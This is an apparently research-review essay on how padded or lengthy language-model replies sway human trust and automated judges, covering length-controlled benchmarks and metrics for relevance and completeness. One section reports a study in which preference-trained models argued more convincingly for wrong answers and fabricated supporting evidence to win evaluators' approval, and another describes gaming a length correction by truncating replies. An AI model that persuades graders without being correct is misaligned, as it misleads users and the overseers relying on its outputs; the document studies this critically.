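In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence, so the answers were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

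In the main experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers. In each answer, the model first wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none, making nine styles in all. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation had about 9 words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

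People trusted an answer less when the model wrote that it was not sure, but longer explanations also raised their confidence. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored a difference between long and short explanations by 25 to 1, and between short explanations and none by more than 100 to 1. These figures show that length had an effect, but not how large it was.

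Long explanations did not seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones in a study by Steyvers and colleagues. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a person has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. It was 0.54 for people who saw long explanations and 0.57 for people who saw none, and the data favored no real difference by about 4 to 1. The models' internal probabilities did much better on these questions, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

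Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. That interpretation is reasonable, but the long explanations also contained more reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. It first writes that it is not completely sure the answer is velocity, then ends a long explanation by writing that the carts would indeed have the same velocity. That last sentence might make a reader more confident, whatever the explanation's length. The experiment would have isolated length better if the additional words had given no reasons.

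People who thought they knew more about a subject were not clearly better at spotting wrong answers. This does not contradict Wood and colleagues, who measured what people could actually recall and studied opinions on a familiar issue.

Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording about certainty matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A short, truthful statement of uncertainty was therefore more informative than a long explanation. It did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, though, because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they doubted.

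### Explanations for wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured all three outcomes in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta that was right half the time. Theta gave its answer either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, and some replies also had links to sources. The table covers the replies without links.

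| | Bare answer | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Rating of the justification, right answer (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 |
| Rating of the justification, wrong answer (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Would ask a follow-up question, right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Would ask a follow-up question, wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% |

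People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations had a very large effect on ratings but a fairly small one on agreement. Across the assistant's right and wrong answers, people ended up with the correct answer slightly more often with an explanation (47.7 percent of the time) than without one (44.5 percent). The benefit would have been greater with a more accurate assistant.

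The drop in follow-up questions is more worrying, because it was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. An explanation made people feel they could stop asking. If a padded reply with no answer has the same effect, the user may never send the follow-up message that would have got an answer. This is an extrapolation, since every reply from Theta stated an answer.

People did read some of what Theta wrote. By chance, the explanations for three of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory replies 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Length alone therefore can't explain why people agreed, but they still usually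 accepted an answer that the text below it disproved. This suggests that many users would not divide 60 by 8 for themselves when a reply leaves it out.

Links to sources worked differently from explanations. Adding them to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. Most people never clicked a link, but those who did were right more often.

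Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different kinds of explanation. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

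| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning text persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 judgments in each group. The full reasoning, presumably the longest text by far, did not raise it at all. Both made people considerably more willing to accept right answers.

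The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent among those who saw one-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues attribute the high rate without explanations to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but that limitation applied to every group.

People rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, even though another model had written them afterward. They rated the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5 percent. They also accepted the most wrong answers when shown the one-sided arguments, while arguments on both sides best helped them reject wrong answers. The groups were small, so this last result needs to be replicated.

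### Training for approval

If text can be convincing without being correct, training on people's judgments might widen the gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing small models before and after preference training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

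In this study, approval means that an evaluator judged the output correct, not that they liked it. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points on the reading task, under two different reward models, and by 14.3 points on programming, but correctness barely improved. To measure how convincing the errors were, the researchers looked at problems that both versions of a model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
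|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

Wen and colleagues found that the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. One question asked what would happen if institutions redirected funds to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Even if the quotations were genuine, gains to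 a national economy would not show that publishers would have more money.

The training had serious problems, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code, and their *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* gives a fuller account. On the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, although passages averaged about 5,000. The model therefore usually could not have known the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

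The researchers then retrained with the full passages, using a newer model prompted to reason first and the reward model for general preferences. Correctness rose substantially along with the reward. Accuracy fell when they cut the text again, so access to the full passage accounted for much of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two settings. They also found that about 30 percent of the programming task descriptions had been cut short, a milder version of the same problem.

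Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. That is legitimate to study, but the original paper presents the setup as standard practice and mentions neither restriction.

The criticism does not invalidate the finding that human evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct when the grader can't check the facts. It is poor evidence that ordinary preference training has an effect this large, although annotators do sometimes grade replies they have no time to check.

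### What each study measured

The next table sorts the main studies by outcome. "Learning" means only that people ended up with the right answer during the experiment, since none of the studies tested them later.

| Study | Text that varied | Liking | Belief | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Norton | Whether the answer fitted the question | Yes | No | No |
| Wood and colleagues | Wordier versions of the same arguments | Partly, as the speaker's expertise | Yes | No |
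| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and expressed certainty | No | Yes | Yes, but not compared by length |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanations and sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Palod and colleagues | Type of explanation | Yes | Yes | Only as judging the model's answer |
| Wen and colleagues | Output before and after training | No | Yes | Yes, for the reading task |

None of these experiments tested topical tangents like the breakdown of reserves. Wood and colleagues came closest to testing padding, but they used opinions rather than factual questions. In the experiments with language models, the added text mostly explained or defended an answer. Every reply to a question in those experiments gave an answer, so they offer no direct evidence about whether readers notice question avoidance. Belief is also hard to define when a reply avoids the question, because the reader has no verdict to accept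 or reject.

People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment mostly rejected vague replies, but they saw each one next to a specific reply, so they could tell what it lacked. Chat users normally see only one reply and don't have that comparison.

A direct test could use the reserve question and show each person just one of four replies, which would be either direct or avoiding and either brief or padded. The researchers would ask how good the reply was, whether it answered the question, and how many months of imports the bank could pay for. If people who saw the padded avoiding reply rated it highly but could not give the number, they would have mistaken padding for an answer. If they gave 7.5, the reply would have let them find the answer, but only by doing the division themselves.

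## Correcting automated judges for length

Unlike most chat users, an automated judge is often given two replies side by side, so it could in principle detect that only one answers the question. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, turns such comparisons into a score, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The tested model and a fixed baseline model reply to the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the two replies to each instruction, presented in random order, and gives the probability that the tested model's reply is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. With three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the win rate would be 60 percent. A model compared with itself gets 50 percent.

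A model could raise its win rate by writing better answers, or by writing longer ones if the judge favors length, so the win rate doesn't show why a reply won.

### Do judges still favor longer replies?

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose between replies that a small model had written to three creative-writing prompts. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a draw unless it picked the same reply twice. When one reply was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it.

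The longer replies might have been better, so the researchers used comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer reply, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43 on a measure of bias that compares these two rates of agreement, where 0 means no difference.

Newer judges vary a great deal. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested them on 50 pairs of replies, one an expanded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge was supposed to call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer version minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

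| Judge | Bias toward the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score comes from a net difference of six pairs and may be due to chance. It also isn't clearly a fault, since most readers would prefer the version without the filler. All five judges preferred a complete reply to a cut-off copy at least 88 percent of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude usually penalized missing content.

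*Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in 21 judges, with every bias score below 0.011 on a standard set of chat questions. The paper warns against generalizing from this result because it used only one rubric and one measure of length difference.

Studies of ordinary, unedited outputs tend to find larger effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74 percent of the pairs they decided, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But a longer summary may cover the article better. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3 percent for model judges and 12.9 percent for people, so people shared most of the judges' preference for length.

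A bias toward length does not always change a ranking. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that automated judges of spoken replies favored the longer one when people had called a tie, but the order of the models stayed the same. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and no one model benefited from the bias. A model that consistently gives longer answers than the others would benefit, and preference training can produce such models.

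### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues' correction starts by predicting the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

P(tested model wins) = σ(model + length + instruction)

The model term represents how much better the tested model is than the baseline overall. The instruction term allows for the baseline finding some instructions harder than others. The length term is

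φ · tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ is a coefficient that the regression estimates separately for each tested model. The tanh function flattens out, so that extra length matters less and less. Going from one standard deviation longer than the baseline to two raises the term by only about a quarter.

The researchers then set the length term to zero, keep the other two and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its replies had been as long as the baseline's.

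Suppose the three terms add up to log-odds of 0.8 on a typical instruction, and 0.6 of that comes from length. The raw win rate is σ(0.8), or 69 percent. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55 percent. The model still beats the baseline, but most of its lead has gone. (AlpacaEval does this for every instruction and averages the results.)

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible.

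| Model and measure | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

The adjustment removed nearly all of what GPT-4 Turbo gained from writing more, but its concise replies still scored about 8 points below its normal ones. The gap could be leftover bias, or the concise replies could have left out something useful. The regression can't separate these two explanations.

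The adjusted ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's slightly better than the raw one did, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). People who vote in Chatbot Arena may also like long replies.

A developer could game the correction by cutting off most of a model's replies after a few characters and leaving only the best ones whole. The cut-off replies lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length, so setting the length term to zero discounts them. For a set of GPT-4 replies cut this way, the correction raised the score from a raw 3.7 to 25.9. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected score to 12.2, still more than three times the raw score.

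### The style adjustment in Chatbot Arena

In Chatbot Arena, a user sends a message to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, using models' strengths in place of reward scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

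Each β is a model's strength. The four z values are the differences between the replies in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each γ is the estimated effect of one of these differences on votes. The ranking uses only the β values. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, each γ is the same for all models.

One correction divides the difference in length between two replies by their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts as 0.33 (20/60) when the replies are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 (20/1020) when they are 520 and 500 tokens long.

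Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The researchers warn that length and quality may be correlated for reasons the regression doesn't include. For example, working through a problem step by step makes a reply longer and can make it more accurate.

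The company that runs the site, now called Arena, still publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. The adjusted text ranking was the default view in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker. Arena has also experimented with adding the number of emojis and the emotional tone of a reply to the adjustment, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking, based on people's votes, that adjusts for length, formatting and how long the reply took to load.

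Search is an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the unadjusted search ranking the default in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently than votes on chat answers. Search answers are probably the closest thing Arena ranks to research reports, so an adjustment fitted to chat may not suit reports either.

Automated judges also tend to score longer medical answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on the judge's rubric and ranked 1.31 places better. In six-turn conversations, the differences were 1.23 points and 3 places. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can include a warning that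 a shorter one lacks.

AlpacaEval's method does not transfer directly to benchmarks that grade each answer against a checklist, because they have no baseline reply to match in length. They could instead estimate how their scores change with answer length and publish adjusted scores next to the raw ones. Readers of health and research-report benchmarks should check for a length adjustment like this before comparing models that write very different amounts.

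### When the extra length is information

These adjustments estimate what would happen if only length changed. They therefore face the same objection as attempts to remove length from reward scores, which is that a longer reply may win because it contains more information.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) develop this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* by splitting a reply's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, which they estimate with an entropy measure that does not rise when text only repeats itself.

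They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Three copies of a reply pasted together had the same information mass as the original and lost to it more often than they won. When they asked for more detail without asking for anything undesirable, information mass and win rate both rose. Asking for brevity lowered both. On this account, judges favor longer replies mainly because those replies contain more information.

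Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths before the comparison instead of adjusting for length afterward. They had GPT-4 write reference replies in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The judge compares each tested reply with a reference from the same band. The table shows GPT-4's win rates under three instructions, as judged by people and by GPT-4.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
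|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The researchers compare the first two columns and conclude that length control gives a poor estimate of human preference. This seems a little unfair, because length control is meant to estimate preferences between replies of equal length, but the first column compares replies of different lengths. The third column is a better standard, and the errors measured against it are 6, 2 and 10 points instead of 24, 7 and 17.

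The last of these errors still supports the objection. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical replies to references of similar length 58.9 percent of the time, so they had some advantage besides length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval gave these replies a score of 49.4, slightly worse than GPT-4 with no special instruction. In this case the correction appears to have removed quality along with length.

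Matching lengths also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain from preference training is real. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after direct preference optimization, a method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. The largest model gained 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and 7.0 with length-matched references, while the smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, although the replies had become about 40 percent longer.

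But information can be true and new without bearing on the question. If a user asks only how many months of imports a country's reserves would cover, adding the date the IMF created special drawing rights still increases the reply's information mass. Hu and colleagues tested one condition close to this, in which GPT-4 had to fill its replies with broad, unrelated details. These replies clearly lost to ordinary ones with a similar information mass. So the judge could penalize irrelevance in that condition, but ordinary tangents are less blatant.

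Judges can also prefer an answer with more information even when that information is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers to questions about images. When the more informative answer was the worse one in 32 percent of the pairs, the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance, because much of the judges' earlier success had come from picking the more informative answer.

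### Two replies of the same length

No correction for length can separate a direct answer from a tangent if both are equally long. Here are two possible replies to the question about central bank reserves, each with 22 words:

> Yes, the reserves would pay for 7.5 months of imports, but only 4.5 months if the bank could not sell its gold.

> The reserves consist of gold, foreign securities and claims on the IMF, including special drawing rights, which the Fund created in 1969.

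The two replies have the same number of words, so the length term in the regression is already zero and removing it changes nothing. If a judge gave the second reply log-odds of 0.2, it would win 55 percent of the time both before and after the adjustment. Matching replies by length doesn't help either, for the same reason. Reward models often scored vague replies above specific ones of about the same length, so a length correction would have left most of that preference in place.

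A correction can also fall short when the replies differ in length. In the earlier example with log-odds of 0.8, suppose the longer reply is padded and never answers the question. The adjustment cuts its win rate against the direct answer from 69 to 55 percent, so it still wins more often than it loses. At best, these methods stop rewarding a model for writing more, but they don't penalize it for wasting the reader's time.

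A strict word limit does penalize excess length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is often undefined, since a request for information about a tennis player could call for a few sentences or several pages. It therefore adds a word limit to each instruction, based on the shortest reply from three strong models, and any reply over the limit automatically loses. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time.

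But a reply can meet the limit without being useful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help improving their handwriting. Limited to 20 words, the model replies, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" With 40 words, it recommends regular practice, attention to posture and grip, and guidelines to keep the writing straight. The first reply fits easily under either limit but contains no advice.

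Hu and colleagues' example of successful length matching has the same gap. The instruction is to say whether a tweet that calls a woman an idiot is offensive. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a reply of nearly 600 words to a much shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one. When the researchers replaced the shorter reply with one about as long as the other, GPT-4 and the people agreed. The paper prints only the beginnings and ends of these replies, but none of the excerpts contains an answer. One reply ends by explaining that a definite classification would require "contextual insight and understanding."

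## Measuring whether added detail answers the question

Judging whether a reply answers the question requires comparing what it contains with what the question called for. Length-adjusted win rates and counts of excess characters, like YapBench's, can't show this. The procedure below gives three scores because a single number would mix up padding and question avoidance.

1. Write down the required points before reading the reply. These are the pieces of information a reply must contain to be a complete answer for this user.
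2. Read the reply and score its directness, with 1 if it states an answer, right or wrong, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Split the reply into statements that each make one claim.
4. Mark every statement that correctly supplies a required point. If two statements supply the same point, mark only the first.
5. Divide the number of marked statements by the number of statements to get relevance precision, and by the number of required points to get required-point recall.

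### Scoring the reserve reply

An answer to the question about central bank reserves must include four points: the verdict (yes, for 7.5 months), the total reserves ($60 billion), the monthly cost of imports ($8 billion) and the caveat that the reserves would last only 4.5 months without the gold. The two dollar figures let the user check the division.

The padded reply from the earlier sections states neither figure outright. The version below adds both, which makes it a harder case, because the reply now contains half of what it should. Split into statements, it reads:

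1. The bank holds $60 billion in reserves.
2. Imports cost $8 billion a month.
3. Gold makes up $24 billion of the reserves.
4. Central banks have held gold since the days of the gold standard.
5. Many still value gold in uncertain times.
6. Foreign securities make up another $30 billion.
7. Most of these securities are government bonds.
8. Government bonds earn interest.
9. The remaining $6 billion consists of claims on the IMF.
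10. These claims include special drawing rights.
11. The IMF created special drawing rights in 1969.
12. Reserves are an important buffer against external shocks.

Only the first two statements are required points. The table compares this reply with five others.

| Reply | Directness | Relevance precision | Required-point recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 statements above | 0 | 2/12 | 2/4 |
| The same 12, plus the verdict and the gold caveat | 1 | 4/14 | 4/4 |
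| "Yes. The bank has $60 billion and imports cost $8 billion a month, so the reserves would last 7.5 months, or 4.5 without the gold." | 1 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| "Yes, for 7.5 months, or 4.5 if the gold cannot be sold." | 1 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| "No, only five months." | 1 | 0/1 | 0/4 |
| "That depends on how strong the reserves are." | 0 | 0/1 | 0/4 |

Low precision indicates padding. The second reply answers the question fully, but ten of its 14 statements are not required points. Low recall indicates that information is missing, but not which information. The reply with 12 statements and the one-line answer in the fourth row both have a recall of 2/4, though the first lacks the answer and the second lacks only the figures behind it. Directness distinguishes these two replies. It also distinguishes the wrong answer from the non-answer in the last two replies, which are equally useless by the other scores.

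Precision can rise even when no padding is removed. Adding the verdict and the caveat raised it from 17 to 29 percent, although the reply still had the same ten unneeded statements. Anyone comparing padding in two replies should therefore report the number of unneeded statements as well as the percentage.

Precision also depends on how finely the assessor splits the text into statements. If the assessor joined statements 4 and 5, 7 and 8, and 10 and 11, the first reply would have nine statements, and its precision would be 22 percent instead of 17 percent. A study needs one rule for splitting, and the same person or program should apply it to every reply.

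### The deletion test

A statement can be useful without being a required point, so an assessor can test the other ten statements for padding by removing them one at a time and checking whether the verdict, its support or a needed caveat changes.

In the 14-statement reply, removing the date of special drawing rights changes nothing, but without the amount of gold the reader can't see that the 4.5 months came from (60 − 24) / 8. The amount of gold therefore supports the caveat, even though a complete answer could omit it. The other nine statements can be removed, although an assessor who doubted whether the bank could sell its securities might also keep the statement that most of them are government bonds.

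The test needs two precautions. First, once the assessor deletes a statement as padding, it has to stay deleted while they test the rest. Otherwise, if a reply gives the verdict at both the beginning and the end, the assessor would find that removing either copy changes nothing and delete both, leaving no answer. Second, the assessor has to test only replies that answer the question. The 12-statement reply has no verdict to change, so the test would class even the total reserves as padding. For such a reply, the assessor can first add the missing answer and then see what the existing text contributes.

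### Nugget scoring

Search researchers score answers against lists of points, which they call nuggets. The method dates from 2003, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used it for definition questions. An assessor lists the facts a good answer should contain and labels each one "vital" if an answer can't be good without it or "okay" if it is merely worth having. The assessor then checks every answer against the list.

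Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had GPT-4o do both jobs. It read documents relevant to a question and built up a list of at most 30 nuggets, labeled them, and kept the top 20. It then judged whether an answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support each nugget. The main score is

vital score = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets

For the reserve question, an assessor might class the verdict and the gold caveat as "vital" and the two figures as "okay", especially because this user already knows what imports cost. The 12-statement reply would then score 0/2 instead of 2/4, which better reflects how little it helps.

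The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human assessors on answers from 45 system runs. On 36 questions, people had edited lists that GPT-4o had drafted. The two rankings of the runs had a correlation of 0.89, so roughly 94 percent of pairs of runs were in the same order. When the researchers ranked the answers to one question at a time, the average correlation was 0.49, or about 75 percent of pairs. They conclude that the method works for comparing systems but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

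On another 20 questions, people wrote their lists from scratch, and the correlation between the rankings of runs fell to 0.73. Some of the drop is due to the smaller number of questions, since the edited lists also gave a lower figure, 0.83, on a subset of 20. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest might come from anchoring, with editors staying close to the draft. If a draft can shape an assessor's list, the reply under test presumably can too, which is a good reason to write the required points before reading the reply. Writing a list from scratch took about two and a half hours per question, though, compared with an hour for editing a draft.

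The score covers only recall, as the researchers say, and this is its main weakness as a measure of padding. The 14-statement reply and the four-statement one therefore both get full marks. TREC limits answers to 400 words, which caps the padding but doesn't count it.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives something close to a precision figure for a related exercise, in which systems wrote short reports from news articles in four languages. Human assessors checked 24,399 sentences from these reports and found that 9,485, or 39 percent, mentioned at least one nugget. The other 61 percent are not necessarily all padding, because some may have supported a nugget or contained useful facts that the assessors had not listed. A sentence with a nugget can also contain padding.

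The track's published scores do not use this figure. They measure precision as the share of sentences that the cited documents fully support, so a report with good citations could get a perfect precision score even if it were entirely off the point.

### Scores that need no list

Writing required points for thousands of questions is slow, so developers often use scores that need only the question and the reply. Ragas, a toolkit for testing systems that search documents before answering, has a relevancy score that works backward. A language model reads the reply and writes several questions that it would answer. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, then measures how close each of these is in meaning to the user's question. The score is the average:

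relevancy = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

where q is the user's question, qᵢ is one of the n generated questions and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

A model would probably generate a question like "How long could the reserves pay for imports?" from the direct reply, and it might generate "How large are the country's reserves, and what do they consist of?" from the 12 statements. These are different questions, but both are about a country's reserves. Embeddings largely reflect the general topic, which a tangent shares, so the two questions could have fairly close similarity scores when compared with the original. If the direct reply scored 0.90 and the padded one 0.78, it would not be obvious that 0.78 meant the answer was missing.

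*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that cosine similarity is hard to interpret as an absolute score. It also found that some of the generated questions were wrong or were trivial paraphrases.

More favorable evidence comes from *ragR* (2026), which implements Ragas-style metrics in the programming language R. Its relevance ratings exactly matched those of human annotators for 80 to 90 percent of answers in three experiments. But in two of them, the annotators had rated every answer fully relevant. Those two experiments show that the metric usually rates relevant answers correctly, but not whether it detects irrelevant ones.

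Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, measure conciseness by seeing how far a language model can shrink a reply. The model writes a summary in new words, writes a second summary by selecting sentences from the reply, and makes a third version by deleting every word it considers unnecessary. The paper's formula simplifies to

ConCISE = (1/3) × (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / A

where A is the number of words in the reply and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the lengths of the three shorter versions. If a 100-word reply shrinks to 60, 50 and 70 words, it scores 0.6. A reply that can't shrink at all scores 1. (The paper's text defines the S terms as the number of words removed, which would make wordy replies score higher. That reading does not fit the results, where higher scores went with replies that people found more concise.)

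To test the score, the researchers took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a wordier version of each, with repetition and filler but no new facts. Three people rated the answers. When GPT-4o did the shrinking, the score had a correlation of 0.63 with their ratings, while asking a model to rate conciseness from 0 to 10 gave a correlation near zero. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE matched their choice 90 to 94 percent of the time, though a word count would probably have done about as well if each pair was an original and its padded copy.

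The wordy versions contained no tangents because the instructions forbade new facts. Tangents are probably the score's weak point. After the model shortens a reply, a second prompt checks that each version keeps the original meaning and every named entity, such as a date or a place. This check doesn't use the question, so a version of the reserve reply that dropped the IMF and 1969 would fail, even though the reader needs those details removed. Unlike ConCISE, the deletion test preserves the answer to the question rather than the meaning of the whole reply.

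ConCISE does not measure directness either. "That depends on how strong the reserves are" can hardly be shortened, so it would score close to 1. Ghafari and colleagues also acknowledge that seemingly redundant text may be essential in some fields, as with legally required disclosures in finance.

### Tests for missing information

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, look for what a reply leaves out by comparing it with a set of source documents. The score is

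S = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

They tried three ways of finding the facts. The most complex splits the reply and the sources into single statements, discards source statements irrelevant to the question, and has a language model judge which statements imply which others. A source statement counts as covered if a statement in the reply implies it. With 12 statements in the reply and 40 relevant ones in the sources, this takes 2 × 12 × 40 + 40 × 39 = 2,520 comparisons. The second method turns the texts into questions and compares the reply's answer to each one with the sources' answer. The third puts everything into a single prompt and asks the model to list what is covered and what is missing. It worked surprisingly well, though it was less robust and its results were harder to inspect.

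All three methods can name the missing facts, which helps someone repairing a reply more than a percentage does. Like nugget scoring, however, they don't penalize tangents and may even reward them. The methods filter facts for relevance but do not separate essential facts from optional ones. If a source mentions the usual three-month benchmark for reserves, they could count that benchmark as missing from a reply to someone who had asked about six months, and adding it would raise the reply's score.

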